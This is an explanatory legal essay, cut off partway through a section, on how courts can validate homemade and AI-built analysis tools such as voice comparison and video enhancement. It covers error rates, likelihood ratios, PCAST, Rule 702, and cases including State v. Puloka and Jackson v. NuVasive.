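# Validating homemade AI analysis tools for courts and other adversarial proceedings

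## What a homemade analysis tool is, and what it means to validate one

In litigation, a homemade analysis tool is software that a party builds or assembles to produce evidence for its own case, or that a public agency builds for its own casework, without prior accreditation by an outside body. Such a tool might compare voices, separate the DNA of several people in one sample, sharpen a video, locate a phone or calculate lost profits. Validating it means measuring how well it does its intended job on cases where the tester knows the true answer. For decades, courts have admitted forensic methods that nobody had validated this way, and most of what a judge can now ask of a homemade tool comes from that experience.

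Suppose a shop owner gets a threatening phone call, believes that a former business partner made it, and sues. He spends a weekend using an AI coding assistant to write a program that compares the voices in two recordings. He runs it on the call and an old voicemail from the partner, and it prints "match, 94%". He offers the printout in court, which makes him the proponent of the evidence and the partner its opponent.

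The 94% has no fixed meaning, so a judge would first have to ask what it measures. It could be a similarity score on a scale the coding assistant made up, the share of test recordings the program once got right, or the supposed probability that the partner made the call. Next, the judge would want to know whether anyone has tested the program on pairs of voices with known answers, and how often it printed "match" for two different people. The test recordings should resemble the recording in this case, because a short, angry phone call is very different from clean studio speech. The judge would also ask whether the code does what the owner believes it does, whether a second run gives the same answer, and how many versions he tried before one printed "match". The number of versions matters especially here because the person who chose the settings also wants to win.

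### Four kinds of homemade tool

The shop owner's program counts as written from scratch, even if an assistant typed most of it and it uses other people's code libraries. The opponent can at least ask to read the program's code.

A party can also use a general AI model instead of writing a program. For example, it could upload both recordings to a chatbot and ask whether the same person is speaking. The party then has no code of its own to hand over, only the wording of its request and a model that its maker may soon change.

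A commercial product becomes a homemade tool when someone uses it for something other than its intended purpose. A vendor may have test results showing that its voice-login software works very well for bank customers who calmly repeat a set phrase, but those results are little evidence that it can identify who shouted a threat. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US federal judges, lists Apple's "Find My iPhone," as used in theft and robbery cases, among the machine outputs that have raised reliability concerns. An owner looking for a lost phone can tolerate a location that is off by a house or two, but the same error can harm the people in the wrong house if police rely on it.

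The last kind is the in-house system, which an agency's staff write for the agency's own casework, as New York City's DNA laboratory did. The staff usually know the science far better than a litigant with a coding assistant, but they use the program repeatedly, so one fault can affect many defendants.

Until recently, the cost of programming kept most litigants from building their own analysis tools. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports the closing of decomp.dev, a website where volunteers reconstructed the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. The site's pseudonymous administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and that anyone with an AI subscription could now produce a version for another machine that works at a basic level. Mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe's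 and Microsoft's office products appeared in the same few days. A program that compares two recordings is much simpler to write than any of these.

The administrator also complained that opportunists were rushing out barely working versions. Players notice when a game barely works, but users can't tell a bad voice-comparison program from a good one by looking at the screen, because both print a percentage.

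### Verification, accreditation and credentials

When the partner objects, the shop owner may reply that a software engineer has checked the code, or that the laboratory he hired to run it is accredited. Even if both claims are true, they don't establish how often the program is wrong.

Verification means checking that software meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires a program to measure the average pitch of each voice and print "match" if the two are within five hertz of each other. An engineer could verify that the program does this correctly, but it would still be nearly useless, because a great many people speak at about the same average pitch. Checking the arithmetic alone would also miss errors in the data that a sound formula uses. The National Academies note that DNA software has calculated match statistics from inaccurate FBI data on how common certain genetic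 variants are, published in 1999 and 2001 and amended in 2015.

A program can also pass validation without verification. Suppose a tester runs it on several thousand pairs of recordings and finds few errors, although a bug makes it ignore the second half of every recording. The test measured the program with the bug, so the error rate holds for recordings like those in the test, but not for a call in which the only clear speech comes near the end. This is a good reason to do both checks. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), called for checking both whether a DNA-mixture program's method is valid and whether the software carries it out correctly.

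Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out a stated list of methods. If a laboratory accredited for DNA work starts comparing voices with a home-written script, its accreditation does not cover the script. Even for a listed method, PCAST refused to count accreditation as evidence of accuracy. It grouped accreditation with certification, standardised protocols and codes of ethics as good practices that cannot replace testing, and noted in a footnote that pseudoscientific disciplines have such practices too. Conversely, a university group might publish a program along with a large and careful test of it without ever having dealt with an accreditation body.

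The National Academies warn judges not to confuse an expert's qualifications with the reliability of the method. This is an easy mistake because Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, lets a witness qualify on experience alone. An expert learns little about accuracy from experience if nobody ever finds out the right answers. PCAST cites a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit who testified to an error rate of one in 11 million, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications over 11 years and knew of one mistake. The witness had assumed that every mistake is discovered. When the FBI Laboratory ran tests with known answers, the rate was roughly one in several hundred. A shop owner who says his program has never been wrong makes the same assumption, with far fewer cases. Conversely, a maker with no credentials could write a program that passes every test.

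### Error rates

A voice-comparison program can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reported match between recordings of two different speakers, and a false negative is a failure to match two recordings of the same speaker. The false positive rate is the share of different-speaker pairs that the program labels a match. Sensitivity is the share of same-speaker pairs that it labels a match, so a sensitivity of 90% means a false negative rate of 10%.

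The maker can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold at which the program prints "match". A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the program makes each error. If the shop owner tested his program on 94 pairs of recordings from the same person and six pairs from different people, a program that printed "match" every time would score 94%.

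Counting inconclusive results in the total can also make a method look more accurate than it is. PCAST imagines a method that examiners try 1,000 times, with 990 inconclusive results, ten false positives and no correct answers. The false positive rate is 1% of all trials but 100% of the conclusive ones. The second figure matters to a defendant, because the evidence against a defendant will normally be a conclusive result. PCAST wanted juries to hear the rate among conclusive results, along with an allowance for the size of the test.

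### The likelihood ratio, and how people misread it

Even good error rates are not enough for a court to work out how probable it is that the partner made the call. The court needs the likelihood ratio, and even that is not enough on its own. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the competing hypothesis is true. Here the evidence is that the program printed "match". One hypothesis is that the partner made the call, and the other is that someone else from the relevant population did, meaning the people who could have made it if the partner did not.

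Take a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the figures PCAST uses to illustrate the two terms. The likelihood ratio for a match is then

0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18.

A match is 18 times as probable if the partner made the call as it is if somebody else did. To get from there to a probability that the partner made it, one has to start from the odds before anyone ran the program:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

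If the other evidence leaves the partner and 100 other people, all equally likely to have called, the prior odds that the partner called are 1 to 100. Multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 100, a probability of 18/118, or about 15%. Counting matches gives about the same result. If the program were run on all 101 people, it would print "match" for about five who did not make the call and, nine times in ten, for the one who did, so the partner is one of roughly six people who match.

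Suppose the owner tells the jury, "There is only a 5% chance of a match if he is innocent, so it is 95% certain that he did it." He has confused the probability of a match given innocence with the probability of innocence given a match. Statisticians call this the fallacy of the transposed conditional, and lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy. In the National Academies' playing-card example, the chance that a heart is a queen is 1 in 13, while the chance that a queen is a heart is 1 in 4. In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the US Supreme Court noted that a prosecutor and the government's DNA expert had both made this mistake in front of the jury.

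Reading the ratio as "18 to 1 that he did it" would be right only if the partner had been as likely as not to be the caller before the program ran. Anyone who reads it that way is assuming even odds, which nobody has argued for. The ratio also concerns only who spoke on the recording. Whether the speaker is guilty of anything, or owes damages, depends on the words, the intent and the law.

Some tools report a likelihood ratio instead of a verdict, which is harder to validate. A chemist can check an instrument against a solution of known concentration. Steele and Balding, two statisticians whom the National Academies quote on DNA software, point out that a likelihood ratio has no such true value, because it expresses uncertainty about an unknown event and depends on the model's assumptions. If the shop owner's program printed "40,000", no reference sample could show that the right figure was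 400. A tester can only check, across many pairs with known answers, whether large ratios turn up for different speakers more often than they should. The manual therefore tells judges to assess the reliability of a program's classifications separately from that of its scores, and to consider whether the scores warrant access to the source code.

### Two reports on untested methods

The problem of unvalidated methods predates software. In the 1990s DNA analysis matured into a method with known and very low rates of chance matches, which let scientists check older kinds of evidence. In a 2002 study the FBI used DNA to re-examine 80 pairs of hairs that its examiners had linked under the microscope, and found that nine pairs came from different people. By 2016 DNA had cleared 342 convicted defendants. According to reviews that PCAST cites, roughly half of those convictions rested partly on expert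 testimony that used untested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy.

Congress requested the study that became the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009). Its main finding was that no forensic method except nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to connect evidence to a specific person or source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The committee found few studies of accuracy and few data on how common the compared features are in the population. Examiners also had no feedback telling them when they had been wrong. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, lists toolmarks and firearms, microscopic hair comparison, handwriting and dental evidence among the fields the committee criticised. A National Academies news release, *Badly Fragmented Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*,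 describes forensic institutions as often underfunded and understaffed, with no effective oversight.

The committee called for mandatory accreditation and certification, among other things. In 2015, President Barack Obama asked his advisers what more scientists could do. They focused less on those measures than on explaining what makes a forensic method valid, which they thought the courts lacked a clear account of. Their account divided validity into two parts.

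Foundational validity means that a method can, in principle, give the right answer reliably. To establish it, PCAST required empirical studies by more than one group showing that the method is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, each at a measured level that suits the intended use. Validity as applied means that someone carried out the method reliably in the case at hand. The examiner must have shown the ability to do this, must actually have done it, must let others review the procedures and notes, and must show that the samples in the earlier studies are relevant to the case. PCAST matched foundational validity to the clause of Rule 702 on "reliable principles and methods", and validity as applied to the clause on applying them reliably to the facts. It left the courts to decide, as a matter of law, how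 judges use that rule and the older *Frye* and *Daubert* tests.

A method can have the first kind of validity but not the second. The National Academies give the example of a fingerprint examiner with good credentials and a sound method who compares a print so smudged that no study has covered anything like it. Similarly, if several independent groups had tested the shop owner's program on clear adult speech and found few errors, it would have foundational validity for such speech, but he would still have to show that those results apply to four seconds of shouting on a bad line. In practice he will not be able to show even foundational validity, because nobody but him has tested the program.

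PCAST also distinguished objective methods, whose steps are defined so fully that a machine or an examiner using little judgment can follow them, from subjective ones. A tester may measure each step of an objective method separately, but has to treat the examiner in a subjective method as a black box, giving them many problems with known answers and counting the mistakes. Most software looks objective by this definition, but a program built on a neural network or a chatbot fits it poorly. Although no human judgment enters once the program is running, nobody can lay out its steps and test them one at a time, so the black-box test seems safer.

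### The objections and the reply

Both reports met resistance. One prosecutor told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the 2009 report was an "agenda-driven attack", though the American Academy of Forensic Sciences supported its recommendations. The 2016 report affected trials more immediately because PCAST applied its criteria to individual methods. It accepted fingerprint comparison and the DNA analysis of single-source samples and simple mixtures. It found no adequate support for bitemarks, microscopic hair comparison or matching a shoeprint to one particular shoe. It found one well-designed study of firearms comparison, and support for analysing complex DNA mixtures only within a narrow range. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) said in its summary for prosecutors that the advisers wanted the Justice Department to stop offering evidence from disciplines that failed, and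 federal judges to refuse it, overruling precedent where necessary.

The National District Attorneys Association answered that some forensic methods rest on experience and do not claim to be science, so they need no validation studies. Several forensic organisations said that tests with known answers are valuable but not necessary to establish a method's validity. PCAST (2017) replied in an addendum that none of these respondents had named another way to establish it. Studies showing that no two fingerprints or shoe soles are identical do not establish a method's validity, because they do not test whether an examiner can tell them apart. Some fingerprint specialists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often act on judgment without firm evidence. PCAST thought the analogy poor because a doctor acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and no rule of evidence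 requires a doctor's judgment to be reliable.

The Justice Department and the FBI made a more factual complaint, that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its own criteria. PCAST asked for the studies and received responses from 26 parties citing more than 400 papers, the vast majority of which it had already reviewed. In late December 2016 the Justice Department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to put forward. Specialists on the fingerprint subcommittee of a federal standards body worried that a rush of black-box studies would take money from research into objective methods. PCAST agreed in part, saying that where such studies had already shown a method to be valid, further money was better spent on making the method objective.

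The dispute continued after the council ended. In January 2021 the Justice Department published a statement with three objections. First, it argued that examiners who compare patterns by eye and report in words are not measuring anything, so the standards of measurement science do not apply to them. Second, it said that scientists recognise no single way to validate a method, and that PCAST was wrong to treat its list of design criteria as all-or-nothing. Third, it said that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, called on the department to retract the statement.

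The second objection has some force. Competent scientists do disagree about study design, and a test that misses one criterion can still be informative. The other two objections do little to help the maker of a homemade tool. A program that turns two recordings into a number is measuring something, whether or not an examiner at a microscope is. If error rates differ between laboratories and cases, a judge can learn little about the shop owner's program from a rate based on someone else's software and recordings, so the shop owner has to produce his own.

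## How judges test a tool that an expert witness presents

If the partner objects to the voice comparison, a judge decides whether the jury may hear it, usually at a pretrial hearing. The shop owner would normally present the program through an expert witness, though a draft federal Rule 707 covers machine output that a party offers without one. Suppose he calls the software engineer who checked his code as that expert.

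In federal court the judge applies Rule 702. Ewald, Moldoveanu and colleagues (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, a request that the Supreme Court settle a dispute over the rule, trace its present text to two amendments. In 2000 the drafters added conditions about reliability, and in 2023 they wrote the burden of proof into the rule itself. A qualified expert may now testify only if the proponent shows the judge that the testimony "more likely than not" meets four conditions:

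- the expert's knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that each condition holds. It does not mean that a program passes if it gives the right answer 51% of the time.

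In practice a judge often begins with the witness. The engineer would probably qualify to explain the code, but he may know nothing about how a voice changes between a calm voicemail and an angry call. The judge could then let him describe the program but forbid him to say who was speaking. The judge would next consider the method, asking whether a program of this design can tell speakers apart at all. To assess the application, the judge would ask whether the engineer ran the program with the settings he had tested, on recordings like the test recordings. The drafters reworded this condition in 2023 to cover the opinion itself, so an engineer who ran a sound program correctly would still fail it if he told the jury that the caller was certainly the partner. Finally, "match, 94%" does not help a jury if the witness can't say what the 94% measures.

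In its note to the 2023 amendment, the drafting committee also advises judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, based where appropriate on studies of how often the method is accurate. For a homemade tool, this advice matters more than anything in the rule's text, which doesn't mention error rates.

### Four decisions behind the rule

American courts' first special test for scientific evidence came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which concerned something close to a homemade tool. The psychologist William Marston had devised a lie-detection test based on blood pressure and used it to conclude that James Frye, who was on trial for murder, was telling the truth. Frye's lawyers wanted the jury to hear this, but the trial judge refused. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld that decision because the test had not yet gained general acceptance among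 physiologists and psychologists.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects. The lower courts had rejected their experts' reanalysis of existing studies because other scientists did not generally accept it. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 had replaced *Frye*'s general acceptance test in federal courts, and that trial judges must assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the facts. It suggested asking whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, which standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

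In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which researchers injected infant mice with massive doses. The Supreme Court said that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great, and need not accept an expert's word that the two are connected. A voice program tested only on studio speech leaves a similar gap when the evidence is a shout over a phone line. The Court also held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's decision on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same program, and an appeals court may uphold both.

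In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert had examined a burst tyre by sight and touch and blamed a defect. The Court held that the judge's duty covers all expert testimony, including an engineer's, and that judges may apply the *Daubert* factors flexibly. Experts must be as intellectually rigorous in court as experts in their field are at work. This standard is a problem for the shop owner's engineer, because a company selling voice-recognition software would be unlikely to release it without measuring how often it failed.

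### The Daubert factors and a program with one user

The shop owner's program does best on testability, because anyone with a few thousand labelled recordings could test it overnight. But under *Daubert* a judge also considers whether anyone has tested the method, and nobody has tested this one. That counts against the owner more because the test would have been easy, whereas a geologist with a theory about a single landslide may have no way to test it.

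Peer review is harder to obtain before a trial. If an expert built his program on a published speech-recognition library, the paper about the library does not cover his threshold, how he cleaned the recordings or the code that turns a score into a percentage. Even if he published a paper about the whole program, peer reviewers usually don't run the software.

The expert's program has no known error rate, and probably no standards for its use either. Nobody has specified how long a recording must be, when the program should report an inconclusive result, or how many times he may rerun it with new settings. He also cannot show general acceptance, because he is the program's only user.

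In 1995 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court to which the Supreme Court had returned *Daubert*, also asked whether the experts had developed their opinions in research they were already doing or expressly to testify. A program that a party writes for its own lawsuit falls in the second group. The court recognised that some fields, such as fingerprint comparison, exist mainly for court, so being made for litigation is not always a reason to exclude a tool, but it is a good reason to want test results from someone other than the maker.

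Judges do not decide by counting factors. In the Eleventh Circuit, according to the ruling in *In re Paragard IUD Products*, testimony that fails most of them may sometimes still be admissible. This flexibility could help a good homemade tool get admitted, because publication and acceptance depend on what other people think of a method and can take years, while the owner could have a test and an error rate within weeks. If an outside laboratory tested his program on a large set of suitable recordings and found few errors, a federal judge could reasonably admit it even if no journal had published it and nobody else used it.

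A judge in a state that keeps the *Frye* standard has much less room to admit a new method because it tested well, since the relevant scientists have had no time to accept it. Microscopic hair comparison had decades of users before the FBI checked it against DNA. *Frye* therefore screens out new methods more effectively than untested ones. Its defenders can answer that judges are not scientists and should rely on people who are. That works if the judge asks the right people, but even then the answer may not be clear. New York judges applying *Frye* to the city's in-house DNA program reached opposite conclusions.

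### State v. Puloka

In the Washington case *State v. Puloka* (2024), the result depended on whom the judge asked. Joshua Puloka got into a fight at a bar in 2021 and fatally shot his opponent and two bystanders. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, he said he had tried to calm things down, then fired in self-defence and hit the bystanders by accident. Someone filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone. The footage was blurred and blocky, so the defence wanted to show the jury a clearer version as well as the original.

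The defence's witness was Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He ran the footage through Topaz Video AI, a commercial enhancement program, then through Adobe's editing software. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he openly acknowledged having no forensic training. He did not know what videos the Topaz models had been trained on or whether they used generative AI, and he agreed that their algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

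Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst called by the prosecution, testified that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals, that objects had changed shape and colour, and that the software had removed traces an analyst needs. Any method that enlarges a picture to four times its width and height produces 16 times as many pixels, including the methods Fredericks approved of, so the increase alone is no reason to distrust the software. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* explains that the methods differ in how they fill the new pixels. An older method called nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel, and others blend several recorded pixels by a fixed formula. A generative model adds detail that is likely given its training images, so it might turn a dark smear into a crisp object that the camera never recorded. Resch also describes a proof,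 published at a machine-learning conference in 2024, that the uncertainty of such a restoration has to grow as the picture looks more natural, which means a more convincing picture can be less trustworthy.

Judge McCullough held that the relevant community was forensic video analysts. They had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had argued that the video-production community accepted the tool, and Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* confirms that cinematographers use it widely. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* reports that the defence also cited no appellate decision or article in favour of AI-enhanced video at trial.

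The tool might well have passed if the judge had tested it by its acceptance among video producers. He was right not to, because they had accepted it for making pictures look good, and a filmmaker isn't harmed if the software invents a shirt button. But forensic specialists can also accept an unreliable method. Forensic dentists accepted bitemark comparison for decades, and PCAST found no adequate support for it. For an AI enhancer, a judge might do better to also consider the views of researchers who build such models and measure how often they invent detail.

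Judge McCullough also excluded the video under Washington's versions of Rule 702 and Rule 403, which lets a judge keep out evidence whose risk of misleading the jury far outweighs its value. He wrote that the video "does not show with integrity what actually happened", and he expected a long "trial within a trial" about the model. According to Resch, the defence had offered no validation testing. One possible test would have been to film staged scenes in high resolution, degrade copies until they resembled the phone footage, enhance those copies and count the details that the software got wrong. The ruling does not settle how a court should treat the results of such a test. *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* (Newman, 2024) reports that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the decision but thought courts might eventually accept similar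 technology.

The jury saw only the original footage and convicted Puloka, who received life without parole. No appellate court had reversed the ruling when Resch wrote. The ruling binds no other court because a trial judge made it.

### Jackson v. NuVasive

A year later, a federal judge in Delaware excluded an expert who could not explain the commercial tools he had used. Roger Jackson, a surgeon, had sued NuVasive over his patents on spinal screws. To estimate what the patents were worth, NuVasive's damages expert used two patent-analysis products, Derwent and IPlytics, which helped him count how often later patents had cited Jackson's.

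The damages expert relied in part on Derwent's "Combined Patent Impact" score, which comes from a proprietary algorithm. Panitch Schwarze's *Experts Must Understand Their Sources of Supporting Information* recounts that when Jackson's lawyers questioned him before trial, he admitted he had no understanding of how Derwent calculates the score. Judge Richard Andrews wrote that this made it impossible to test Derwent's conclusion about the patents' value. He called the expert's ignorance "disqualifying on its own", and more worrying because Derwent's machine-learning software had apparently assigned one of Jackson's patents to the wrong company, Medtronic. Andrews excluded the damages opinion under Rule 702. The case continued, and in April 2025 a jury found that NuVasive had infringed five of the seven patents and left damages for a separate proceeding, according to Bloomberg Law's *NuVasive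 Asks Judge to Overturn Verdict on Spinal-Screw Patents* (2025).

The law firm Panitch Schwarze concludes that damages experts should not rely on AI output, which is broader than the order, since the ruling depended on what this expert knew about these tools. Riper and Shah (2025), in *Statistics Tools Chart A Path For AI Use In Expert Testimony*, discuss *Jackson* alongside cases of experts who used chatbots, and are more hopeful. They point to SAS and Stata, two statistics packages that courts now rarely question. In 2004 a federal court accepted an analysis run in Stata even though the expert had not written the code, because he understood the method.

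The comparison is limited because nobody outside the company can recalculate a proprietary score. Statisticians publish the formula for a regression, so an opponent can run the same data through another statistics package and should get the same coefficients.

Judge Andrews' reasoning also leaves out the possibility of testing a program without understanding it, just as PCAST wanted researchers to test fingerprint examiners as black boxes. An economist could check whether patents with higher Derwent scores had sold for more. If they had, the expert would have had some basis for using the score even without knowing the algorithm, but he apparently had no such test and no explanation of the algorithm either.

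The shop owner could be in the same position with a program he made himself, because an AI assistant wrote most of the code and he may not be able to explain it. His engineer could read the code and explain it instead. But that would only be verification, so the engineer might answer the objection in *Jackson* and still have an unreliable method.

### Admissibility or weight

An expert can also put poor data into a sound program. Federal appeals courts disagree, at least in what they write, about whether the judge should then exclude the expert's opinion or let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

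*Sommerville v. Union Carbide* brought this dispute to the Supreme Court. Lee Ann Sommerville sued two companies over a West Virginia chemical plant. She said its emissions of ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer, had left her needing regular medical tests. Her expert, Ranajit Sahu, used an air-pollution program called AERMOD to estimate how much of the gas people had breathed between 1984 and 2019. Nobody challenged AERMOD, but the trial judge objected to Sahu's inputs. These included 1984 emission figures that Union Carbide had called "drastically overstated" and on-site wind readings from 1985 and 1986 that he applied to the whole period. The judge faulted Sahu for not validating the company's figures before using them, and excluded his testimony.

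In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit reversed, two to one. Sahu had given reasons for his choices, such as the lack of any other on-site wind data. The majority held that questions about the "factual underpinnings" of an opinion affect its weight, not its admissibility, and added that "Nothing in Rule 702 requires an expert witness to 'validate' data." Chief Judge Diaz dissented because he thought that choosing inputs is part of a modeller's method, and that an expert who uses faulty assumptions should not escape scrutiny just because the modelling software is good.

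Ewald and colleagues, who represent the companies, argue that the First and Fourth Circuits disagree with five others. In those five, they say, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert has a sufficient factual basis before leaving any remaining doubts to the jury. For example, in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025), an expert's theory about the cause of a disease depended on the plaintiff not being obese. A medical fact sheet supported that assumption, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the expert's exclusion because one sheet was not enough to show that the assumption was more likely than not true. In its 2023 note, the committee favours this reading and criticises courts that always treat the sufficiency of an expert's basis as a question of weight.

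Sommerville's lawyers replied that there was no real split. Gomez, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Brief in Opposition to Petition for Certiorari*, cite Fourth Circuit decisions that upheld the exclusion of expert testimony because of bad data. One expert had used inaccurate time stamps to work out when rain began before a highway accident, and another had used a database that left out hundreds of job applicants. Even in *Sommerville*, the majority accepted in a footnote that a judge may exclude an opinion that lacks support in the record, but it forbade excluding an opinion because the judge disagreed with the expert's choice of data or thought the conclusion wrong.

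Both sides were arguing for clients, and each is partly right. The Fourth Circuit does exclude experts for bad data, so it has no absolute rule against it. But trial judges quote its broad sentence about factual underpinnings, and Ewald and colleagues found that within four months of the decision, three judges in Maryland and the Carolinas had treated such challenges as matters for the jury. The argument also continues within the Federal Circuit, which they count as strict. In *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies* (2026), DePuy complained that a patent expert had treated anything a person could grasp as a handle, contrary to the trial court's definition. Judge Prost dissented, objecting to an approach "where everything's a fact or weight issue for the jury", as Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries January 28, 2026* (2026) reports.

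The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in May 2026, with Justice Alito taking no part, according to the docket in *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville* (2026). Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the different wordings remain in force.

The Fourth Circuit's sentence about validation concerns the data that went into a program whose reliability nobody disputed, so quoting it would not answer a challenge to whether a homemade tool works. That question falls under the separate condition on reliable methods, which a judge in any circuit must find satisfied before the jury hears the evidence. The split between circuits matters more to a maker who has tested a program, but not very well. Suppose the owner's engineer tested it on 60 pairs of recordings, none of them shouted. The partner would say that this is no basis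 for calling the method reliable. The owner would say that the size and choice of the sample are factual details for the jury, an argument more likely to succeed in the Fourth Circuit than in the Ninth.

### Whether cross-examination is enough

The Fourth Circuit majority relied on a sentence in *Daubert* that names cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". That sentence applies only to evidence the judge has already found admissible, and it gives no standard for how shaky evidence can be and still be admitted.

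Cross-examination can damage an expert's testimony by exposing ignorance or bad practice, but it can't supply a number that nobody has measured. In *Puloka*, it revealed what the videographer did not know about his software, and pre-trial questioning did the same with NuVasive's expert. Resch suggests asking how many settings the operator tried and why he chose this output over the others.

Take the earlier figures for the voice program, a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, which make a match 18 times as probable if the partner made the call. Suppose a test on shouted speech finds the same sensitivity but a false positive rate of 30%. The partner's lawyer can put that to the engineer, and the likelihood ratio falls to

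0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3.

The jury then knows that the match is weak evidence, and roughly how weak. If nobody has run the test, the lawyer can only ask whether the engineer knows the error rate for shouting. The engineer can say no and add that the program has worked every time he has used it. The jurors may discount the match, but they can't tell whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

The partner could test the program himself if the owner handed it over, but he would have to pay for the testing and take on a burden that Rule 702 puts on the owner. He may also prefer to settle before a jury hears the cross-examination. Ewald and colleagues stress this pressure to settle in large civil cases, where losing at trial can cost a defendant far more than settling.

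The best reason for leaving weak evidence to a jury is that judges make scientific mistakes too. In *Sommerville* the trial judge reasoned that one place cannot have winds from several directions at once, and the appeals judges agreed that a court should not play amateur scientist in this way. Excluding evidence can also end a case. Sommerville, for example, had no other evidence of how much gas she had breathed. These are good reasons for a judge to be slow to choose between two imperfect sets of weather data, but they are weaker when a program has no test results at all, because a judge doesn't need scientific training to notice a missing error rate. A judge can insist on a test under conditions reasonably close to those of the case and leave arguments about its details to the jury.

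### A criminal defendant's right to present a defence

In *Puloka*, as in *Frye*, a defendant on trial for murder relied on the untested tool. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to present a defence, which raises the question of whether judges should test their tools less strictly than the prosecution's.

The Supreme Court has struck down one blanket ban on a type of evidence and upheld another. In *Rock v. Arkansas* (1987), it struck down a state rule barring all hypnotically refreshed testimony, as applied to a defendant's own account of a shooting, because the rule did not let courts consider whether a particular account was reliable. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), it upheld a military ban on polygraph results, which an airman had wanted to use in his defence, and noted that scientists had reached no consensus on the polygraph's reliability. A defendant with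 a homemade tool can cite *Rock* to argue that the judge should examine that tool instead of rejecting all AI output. *Scheffer* makes it hard to argue that the judge must accept the tool without evidence that it works.

A better argument for leniency is that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the defendant only has to leave a reasonable doubt. Suppose the phone threat led to a criminal charge, and the partner's own program reports "no match". Tests show that it reports "no match" 20% of the time when the speaker is the same and 95% of the time when the speakers are different. The likelihood ratio for "no match" is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, so the result cuts the odds that he made the call to about a fifth of what they were. A one-in-five error rate would be alarming in a tool that helped to convict someone, but this result could fairly add to a jury's doubt.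 The argument supports admitting a weak tool for the defence only if both rates have been measured, because the likelihood ratio can't be calculated without them.

Many defendants can't afford a validation study, but courts could pay for one. In *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985), the Supreme Court required states to give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when sanity is likely to be a significant issue at trial, and the same reasoning could extend to software validation.

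A judge should also consider what the defendant would lose if the evidence were excluded. Puloka lost relatively little, because the jury saw the original footage and, according to Casebriefs, a second defence expert could work from it. The decision would be harder if a recording were unintelligible without the tool and might contain the only evidence of innocence. Rule 702 makes no exception for defendants, but the judge has discretion over how much testing is enough. In that harder case, a judge might accept a test on a few dozen similar recordings if the expert told the jury the margin of error.

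## What happens when the output is offered without an expert

Suppose the shop owner can't afford the engineer, or fears what the engineer would admit under questioning. He takes the stand and tells the jury only that he loaded two recordings, ran the program and read "match, 94%" on the screen. The partner objects that nobody has shown the program to be reliable. Rule 702 may not help the partner, because it governs expert testimony and the owner hasn't called an expert.

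The partner could object under Rule 701, which bars lay witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge. The owner would reply that he has no opinion about voices and is only reporting what the program printed. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) describes the same problem with facial recognition, where the witness merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

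Because of this gap, a party can be better off calling a witness who knows less. The court excluded NuVasive's damages opinion because its expert could not explain the Derwent score. If an office assistant had looked up the score and read it to the jury, Rule 702 would not clearly have required anyone to explain it.

### Why authenticity is a lower bar

Before the jury sees an exhibit, the proponent must authenticate it by offering enough evidence that it is what he says it is. A genuine printout from a useless program is authentic even though it is unreliable, but a deepfake of the partner's voice is not authentic.

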